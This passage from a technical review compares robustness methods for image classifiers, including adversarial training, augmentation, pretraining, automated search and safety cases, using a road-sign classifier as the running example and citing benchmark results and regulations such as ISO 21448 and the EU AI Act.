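The inner maximum finds the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, with no pixel changing by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Madry and colleagues formalised the method this way, as *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, recounts. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it for each batch:

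1. Add a small random change to every photograph.
2. Take a small step of the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change larger than $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often about ten times.
5. Update the weights using the altered photographs and their original labels.

Each repetition takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so ten repetitions make training take about 11 times as long. A two-hour run becomes 22 hours, and five seeds take more than four days.

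The network also loses accuracy on unaltered images, because it has to give up features that help classify them but that an attacker can reverse with a small change. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared published robust models with ordinary ones. The last column covers only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Benchmark and largest change per pixel | Robust models | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean loss of ordinary accuracy |
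|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.3% of attacked images correctly. Its accuracy on attacked images is much higher than the 47% Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2018, but an attacker can still change a correct answer to a wrong one on about 18% of images. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. For ImageNet, Bunzel took some of the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe, which probably makes the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with robustness look smaller than it is.

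These accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Weaker tests can be badly misleading, because some defences only make the gradient useless to the attacker. According to *Auto-ART*, when AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models, the original robustness figures for most were over 10 points too high.

Adversarial training often leads to overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Accuracy on unaltered images may not reveal this, so the builder has to attack some validation images after each epoch and keep the weights that classify them most accurately. Stopping early limits the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't close the gap between accuracy on attacked training images and attacked test images, partly because robust learning needs more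 data than standard learning.

A network trained against one kind of attack may also fail against another. *Auto-ART* cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. This matters for road signs because physical attacks often use printed patches or stickers, as Gupta and Passerone note. These change a few pixels by a large amount, whereas the training above covers small changes to every pixel. An 8-point loss in accuracy would also triple the builder's ordinary error rate, from 4% to 12%. Adversarial training makes more sense for a service that accepts uploaded images, because an attacker can change their pixels directly.

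### Does adversarial training help with distribution shift?

Training on adversarially perturbed data can help or harm robustness, depending on which features are easiest to learn. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (January 2026) analysed a linear classifier with two features. The core feature, like the sign itself, always matches the class, while the other, like the hedge in the background, usually does. They trained one classifier, used it to alter the training data, and trained a second on the altered data. They then compared the two on test data in which the background was no longer linked to the class.

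When the background was easier to recognise than the core feature and strongly linked to the class, the alterations could increase reliance on the background. Limiting the change to each entry, as in the formula above, helped when the link was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to recognise. Limiting the total length of the change brought no consistent benefit.

Standard adversarial training gave the same pattern, but all the experiments used linear classifiers on two-dimensional synthetic data. In photographs, it is hard to measure which feature is easier. The builder's data, in which 95% of the stop signs are in front of a hedge, could be the harmful case, so she should compare worst-group accuracy with and without adversarial training.

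Evidence from real images is more encouraging for corruptions. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related method that also alters each training image by following the gradient. The method cut a ResNet-18's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 25.1% to 19.5%, even though they tuned it on clean images.

### Searching for an architecture and settings

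Bakhshi Germi recommends choosing the architecture and training settings by automated search, because comparing them by hand is slow and requires an expert. A search program trains many candidates and keeps the one that does best on validation images.

The objection is that a search can only improve what its validation set measures. If that set contains only photographs taken in dry weather, a setting that helps in the rain will not score higher for it. The thesis partly anticipates this by recommending proper validation benchmarks, but assembling them is most of the work.

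Hanselle and colleagues measured how much the choice of validation images matters. They divided 19 kinds of corruption into four groups and searched over several robustness methods and their combinations. The table shows error on corrupted images, which was 25.1% with ordinary training.

| Images used to choose | Best single method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 24.4% | 24.0% |
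| The other three groups of corruption | 16.7% | 14.8% |
| The same group as in the test | 14.0% | 12.2% |

The search gained almost nothing when it used clean validation images, and it did not select the gradient-based method that would have reached 19.5%. Using corrupted validation images made a large difference, even when their kinds of corruption differed from those in the test.

The penalty is sometimes smaller. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) examined six searches over settings such as the learning rate, for networks that label each pixel of a medical image. In five of them, the setting that did best on validation images did not do best on at least one shifted test set. But the differences in the polyp and skin searches were too small to matter, and the validation choice still did best on average across three shifted sets of polyp images. A dry validation set may therefore be good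 enough for tuning a learning rate but much too narrow for deciding whether a robustness method is worth using.

A large search also favors candidates that score well by luck. If the builder compares 100 equally good candidates on 2,000 photographs, the winner may score up to a percentage point above its true accuracy. She can limit this by searching with one seed per candidate, retraining the best three with five seeds each, and choosing the one with the highest average accuracy on dry and rainy validation photographs. She should measure the final accuracy on photographs from towns and rainy days that she left out of both training and the search.

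## How reviews compare the families of mitigation

The road-sign builder cannot try every remedy in the previous sections, so she might look for a publication that compares them. In a literature review, researchers judge the remedies by reading the papers that proposed them. In a comparative experiment, they test many remedies themselves on the same images.

Suppose one paper reports that augmentation raised accuracy in the rain from 70% to 78%, and another reports that domain adaptation raised it from 80% to 85%. A reviewer cannot tell from these papers alone which remedy is better, because they may have used different photographs, networks and amounts of tuning. She can still find out what each remedy needs and why it might fail. Running both on the same photographs would settle which is better on those photographs, but the ranking might change on others and would cover only the remedies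 tested.

### Reviews that match remedies to problems

Zhang and colleagues divide the remedies into twelve topics, four for each of their three assumptions, and discuss each topic separately. An overall ranking would have been difficult because researchers have defined robustness in different ways. The review lists 13 studies from 1992 to 2018 whose definitions range from coping with few training samples to rejecting outliers and resisting deliberate attacks. A method called robust in one study may never have been tested against the definition used in another.

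Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, matched nine safety concerns to ten approaches. They worked on automated driving at Bosch and defined a safety concern as an underlying problem that can make a system unsafe, such as poor labels. They list reliable confidence estimates as a response to five of the nine concerns and testing as a response to four. They add regular updates to deal with changes in the world over time. Cars send back unusual images, and engineers train and check a new network to replace the old one. Their only approach to poor labels is a set of labelling guidelines, with checks that labellers follow them.

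The reviews weigh the evidence most closely for adversarial examples. They judge that only two defences had some acceptance among researchers by 2020. One was adversarial training, and the other was a method that gives a proven limit on how much damage a permitted change can do but makes training much slower. Researchers had quickly broken several other defences, including one that compressed each image before classifying it.

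*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2022), a survey by Houben and colleagues, covers practical methods for a wide range of shortcomings, including poor generalisation, implausible predictions, vulnerability to deliberate attacks and decisions that people cannot interpret.

Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, expanded the Bosch list to fourteen concerns and deliberately left out ratings of remedies. They argue that a list of concerns can carry over between driving projects, while a remedy and its evaluation usually depend on the system and task. One remedy can also address several concerns. Combining sensors, for instance, can help defend against attacks, reduce flicker in predictions between video frames, and estimate uncertainty.

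The list covers networks that locate objects or label every pixel and excludes classifiers that give one answer for a whole image. The builder of the road-sign classifier can still use most of it as a checklist, since it includes poor labels, changed conditions and overlap between training and test data.

### One recommended remedy for each training concern

Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu (2022), in *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods*, criticise earlier lists, including the one by Willers and colleagues, as vague or incomplete. They describe the existing remedies for each concern, discuss their weaknesses and usually suggest a backup plan. In his 2024 thesis, Bakhshi Germi recommends one approach for each of the four concerns that arise in training:

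| Concern | Remedies considered | Recommendation | Drawbacks named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete dataset | Out-of-distribution detection, open-world learning, adversarial training | An ensemble | Detection costs accuracy; open-world learning takes a lot of computation; attackers develop new attacks |
| Inadequate dataset | Domain adaptation, combining several sensors | Several sensors and regular retraining | Adaptation needs good images from the new conditions and a good starting network |
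| Insufficient or noisy dataset | Robust losses, relabelling, augmentation, synthetic images, training with few or no labels | Iterative labelling, then synthetic images | Clean labels are expensive; synthetic images may not match reality; training with fewer labels is usually less accurate |
| Ill-matched architecture | Automated search for an architecture and settings | Automated search with proper validation benchmarks | The search takes a lot of computation; choosing by hand takes time and an expert |

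Most of these drawbacks apply to remedies that the thesis considers but does not recommend. It lists no drawback for an ensemble, for example, even though an ensemble requires extra computation.

In the slides for their 2022 paper, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu list the drawbacks of current remedies as lost accuracy, high demands on time and computing, and the need for experts. Expertise matters when deciding how heavily to penalise a dangerous error compared with a harmless one. According to the thesis, a badly designed penalty can prevent training from converging.

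None of the four recommendations is based on a measured comparison with the alternatives. The thesis reports experiments on a selective classifier, data recalibration and the adaptation method IFMix, but not on an ensemble, a second sensor, synthetic images or an automated search. The data recalibration experiments partly support iterative labelling, because the method repeatedly corrects labels.

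Other researchers' experiments support some of the recommendations better than others. Regular retraining has the best evidence, because training on images from the test locations beat every other method on the wildlife photographs by a wide margin. Generated images helped weak classifiers much more than strong ones, and sometimes lowered accuracy. Automated search for robustness methods worked well only when the validation set included corrupted images.

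The thesis also claims that the cost of a clean dataset grows exponentially with its size. This seems wrong for road signs, because checking twice as many labels takes about twice as long.

### Testing 26 methods on the same images

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 methods from seven families on 168 pairs of training and test sets, in more than 100,000 experiments.

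They constructed 165 of the pairs from five datasets that record several properties of each image. In one of these, dSprites, the classifier has to name a drawn shape, and each shape also has a colour, a background and a size. The researchers produced three kinds of shift by choosing which images to train on:

- Shortcut: the colour matches the shape in all but 1% of the training images.
- Under-represented values: only a few training images show a red shape.
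- Unseen values: no training image shows a blue shape, but some test images do.

The test images contain every combination equally often. Each dataset gives 33 pairs: 9 with one kind of shift, 18 with two and 6 with all three. The remaining three pairs come from real collections with natural shifts: iWildCam (animals photographed by new cameras), fMoW (satellite images from other times and regions) and Camelyon17 (tissue from another hospital).

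The table shows average accuracy for each family. The pretrained networks had trained on ImageNet first.

| Family | Example | Constructed, from scratch | Constructed, pretrained | Real, from scratch | Real, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | ResNet-50 | 57.3% | 80.7% | 51.0% | 67.0% |
| Augmentation | AutoAugment | 69.8% | 83.7% | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| De-biasing, which targets shortcuts | OccamNets | 64.7% | 77.8% | 47.9% | 61.5% |
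| Worst-case methods | Group DRO | 61.6% | 78.5% | 44.3% | 63.3% |
| Single-domain generalisation, which creates harder or restyled images or makes the network ignore style | L2D | 63.2% | 80.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation, which penalises features that vary between conditions | IRM | 60.5% | 81.0% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Large models with no training on the task | GPT-4o | Not applicable | 82.3% | Not applicable | 32.2% |

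Pretraining made the biggest difference. On the constructed datasets, it raised a plain ResNet-18 from 62.4% to 81.5%, while the best augmentation method without pretraining reached 71.5%. Augmentation was the best family on these datasets with or without pretraining. The three de-biasing methods helped on average without pretraining, but with it they all did worse than the plain ResNet-18.

Jeon and colleagues conclude in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* that augmentation is also best on real images, but their evidence is weak. Without pretraining, augmentation averaged 51.2%, below the plain ResNet-18's 53.9%. With pretraining, it averaged 68.3% against the ResNet-18's 61.6%, but the ResNet-18 may be the wrong baseline. According to the paper's appendix, the augmentation methods used 11,640 MiB of memory on iWildCam, exactly as much as a plain ResNet-50,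 while a ResNet-18 used 3,274 MiB. If they ran on a ResNet-50, the right baseline is the plain ResNet-50's 67.8%, and the average gain is only half a point.

The appendix also gives results for each real dataset. These are the accuracies of some of the pretrained networks, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| Method | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 66.8% | 49.8% | 86.8% | 67.8% |
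| Plain ViT | 69.8% | 51.7% | 91.3% | 70.9% |
| AutoAugment | 70.2% | 50.1% | 90.6% | 70.3% |
| L2D | 64.1% | 45.7% | 94.9% | 68.2% |
| OccamNets | 67.3% | 46.5% | 81.8% | 65.2% |
| Group DRO | 63.2% | 49.1% | 81.0% | 64.4% |
| IRM | 57.4% | 30.9% | 85.5% | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o, no training on the task | 51.8% | 25.6% | 58.1% | 45.2% |

A plain ViT, with no remedy beyond pretraining, had the best average, though its lead over AutoAugment is too small to mean much. A different method did best on each dataset. L2D was best on the tissue images by more than three points but did worse than the plain ResNet-50 on the other two datasets.

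The study does not test group DRO fairly. Group DRO needs the strong penalty on large weights described in the section on shortcuts, but the search that Jeon and colleagues list varies the learning rate and not that penalty. For the constructed datasets, they also chose settings using images with the same shortcuts as the training set.

The constructed datasets are also small, with training sets of 49 to 1,600 images. The test set for DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs, has 80 images, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The averages over many pairs are more reliable, but they mainly reflect training with very few images, and the road-sign builder has 20,000.

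A pass through iWildCam took 7% longer with AutoAugment than with the plain ResNet-50, and two and a half times as long with OccamNets. Group DRO added no time. PnD, another de-biasing method, used more than five times the memory. These times probably understate the differences in computation, because a ResNet-18 and a much larger ResNet-101 took almost equally long. Loading the images may have limited the speed.

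### When several shifts occur together

Several kinds of shift can occur together, as when a road-sign classifier is used in rain, with a new camera and against misleading backgrounds. Jeon and colleagues compared combinations of shifts mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where they could keep the training sets about the same size. Accuracy generally fell as they added more kinds of shift.

Shortcuts were an exception. They were the hardest single shift, harder even than under-represented and unseen values combined, and adding another shift to a shortcut barely lowered accuracy further. One plausible reason is that a network that identifies shapes by their colour already gets most test images wrong, so a new background can cause few additional errors.

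This gives the builder a reason to check for the hedge shortcut before spending weeks on rain. However, the experiment used an extreme shortcut, with only 1% of the training images breaking the pattern. In her photographs the figure is 5%, so rain might matter more.

### Large models without training on the task

Jeon and colleagues also tested the images on models that can classify from class names or written instructions, including CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. These models averaged 82.3% on the constructed datasets but only 32.2% on the real ones. On the tissue images, where guessing gets 50%, GPT-4o reached 58.1%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

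The wording of the instructions strongly affected scores. On dSprites, LLaVA-1.5 scored 49.0% when the instruction was to "classify the image" and 86.4% when it was to classify the object in the image. When testing such a model on road signs, it is better to compare several wordings on validation photographs and use the test photographs only for the best one.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on the task, by adjusting a small set of added weights, removed most of the weakness. Its accuracy rose from 4.6% to 91.1% on iWildCam and from 16.3% to 72.7% on fMoW, far above every method in the table. The appendix doesn't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs. Results for another model, InstructBLIP, were erratic, at 99.9% on the tissue images and 12.1% on iWildCam. Fine-tuning a large model therefore looks promising, but the builder would have to confirm that it works on her own images.

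### Where the reviews disagree

Bakhshi Germi assigns one main remedy to each concern, while the Bosch engineers expect remedies to overlap in the concerns they address. Experiments by Jeon and colleagues support overlap, at least for distribution shifts. A method that helped with one kind of shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. This may not hold for other assumptions. For example, training only on low-loss images protects against some wrong labels but can remove a rare class from the training data.

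The reviews also differ on what to do when conditions change. Willers and colleagues propose confidence estimates and updates, while Bakhshi Germi proposes extra sensors and retraining. Both approaches include training on new images, which the wildlife results support. The study's 26 methods include neither extra sensors nor domain adaptation, so the results cannot show whether either is worthwhile.

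Willers and colleagues try to prevent label errors with guidelines, while Bakhshi Germi repeats the labelling and adds synthetic images. The medical benchmark LNMBench cannot be used to choose between these approaches because it compares training methods that involve no human work on the labels. A builder can use both, and label audits have at least shown that ranking labels well by how likely they are to be wrong finds most of the errors with a fraction of the work of a full check.

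Bakhshi Germi doubts adversarial training because attacks evolve as fast as defences. Defences against small changes to every pixel have nevertheless improved a great deal since 2018, as the tests on CIFAR-10 showed. But Willers and colleagues consider such attacks on cars unlikely, since the attacker would need access to the car's electronics. They worry more about stickers on signs, which the CIFAR-10 tests do not cover.

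Abrecht and colleagues doubt that anyone can rate a remedy independently of the task. The results on the three real datasets support them, since a different remedy did best on each. Pretraining comes closest to a general recommendation, because it raised the average accuracy of every trained method on both the constructed and the real datasets.

The table below lists the main families of mitigation. "Common test" means researchers ran several methods on the same data, and "judgement" means a reviewer recommended or discussed the family without such a test.

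| Assumption | Family | What it needs | Evidence | Stated drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed world | Out-of-distribution detection | Known images to set a threshold | Common test | Lost accuracy |
| Closed world | Ensembles | Several trained networks | Judgement | None in the thesis |
| Closed world | Open-world learning | Labels for the new classes | Judgement | Computation; may weaken the original classes |
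| Closed world, in the reviews' schemes | Adversarial training | A limit on the attacker's changes | Common test | New attacks; lower ordinary accuracy |
| Identical distribution | Pretraining | A network trained on a large collection | Common test | Results vary with the dataset |
| Identical distribution | Augmentation | A guess at how images will change | Common test | Can overfit to the changes used in training |
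| Identical distribution | Domain adaptation | Images from the new conditions | Common test, often by a method's own developers | Needs a good starting network |
| Identical distribution | Extra sensors | More hardware | Judgement | None in the thesis |
| Identical distribution | De-biasing and worst-case methods | Often group labels | Common test | Limited gains outside their original benchmarks |
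| Clean labels | Guidelines and repeated labelling | People's time | Judgement; common test for finding errors | Cost |
| Clean labels | Robust losses, sample selection, semi-supervised training | Sometimes the noise rate | Common test | Semi-supervised training is usually less accurate than full supervision |
| Big data | Synthetic images | A generator or simulator | Common test | May not match reality |
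| Suitable settings | Automated search | Validation images like those in use | Common test | Computation |

### How a comparison enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bakhshi Germi recommends safety cases because existing verification methods require an explanation of how a network reaches its answers, and nobody can fully explain this for a large network.

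Abrecht and colleagues connect their concerns to a safety case through the model of cause and effect in ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. It deals with systems that cause danger even though nothing in them has broken. One of their examples concerns a road sign:

1. The training data contain nothing like a certain sign that requires drivers to stop. This is the safety concern.
2. The network therefore has a weakness, which stays hidden until the car meets such a sign.
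3. The network fails to recognise the sign.
4. The car does not stop.

If the network confuses the sign with another that also requires stopping, the error causes no danger. A safety case therefore has to examine how each error affects what the car does, which accuracy does not measure.

A published comparison can justify the choice of a remedy in such an argument. The builder could cite Jeon and colleagues to justify starting from a pretrained network, and cite their time and memory figures to explain why she didn't use OccamNets. Abrecht and colleagues want engineers to justify such decisions and provide evidence about their possible side effects. However, a comparison on images of animals and tissue cannot show that her classifier is safe in the rain.

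She needs her own measurements for that. Suppose the safety case requires the classifier to recognise at least 95% of signs in the rain. Her earlier test gave 80%, with a margin of error of 2 points, so the classifier does not meet the requirement. If retraining on rainy photographs raises the result to 97% on 1,500 new ones, with a margin of 0.9 points, it meets the requirement for the conditions in those new photographs.

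The choice of 95% as the requirement is harder to justify. Willers and colleagues admit that nobody knows in general when a concern has been dealt with well enough, and that in many cases the threshold can't be calculated. They suggest judging errors by their effect on the car. Missing an object in one video frame may do no harm, because the tracking software can fill the gap, but missing it in several consecutive frames is much more serious.

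This argument can easily make a system look safer than it is. A classifier that misses 20% of signs in single frames would miss a sign in ten frames in a row only about once in ten million times if its errors were independent. But the same rain and dirty lens affect every frame, so the builder has to measure how often the classifier misses a sign in every frame of a sequence.

### Data requirements in standards and law

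Older safety standards are poorly suited to neural networks. Willers and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the main standard for functional safety in cars, does not cover a network that works as built but gives a wrong answer. ISO 21448 covers this case and requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in use. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, grades safety functions from one to four by how much they must reduce risk. According to Bakhshi Germi, it advises against using artificial intelligence at level two and above. He also discusses UL 4600, which gives a safety-case approach for autonomous vehicles but little practical guidance on building the system.

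Abrecht and colleagues wrote that safety concerns had inspired ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles that was then in preparation. ISO published it in December 2024. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. Neither Bosch paper quotes its conditions for data, so a builder who wants to claim conformity must work from the specification itself.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the place and setting of use, and developers must look for gaps and biases. These requirements resemble the thesis's description of complete, adequate, ample and clean data, but the article sets no minimum number of images and no maximum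 error rate. Because data must be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", a few wrong labels do not automatically break the rule.

Article 10 would not apply directly to the road-sign classifier as a safety component of an ordinary type-approved car. Such cars remain under their own approval rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules. Article 10 can apply directly to other image classifiers, such as one in a medical device.

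The Act, as passed in 2024, set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists and 2 August 2027 for safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 10 binds a listed high-risk system in December 2026 depends on the outcome of that proposal, so developers should check the dates in the Act's current text.
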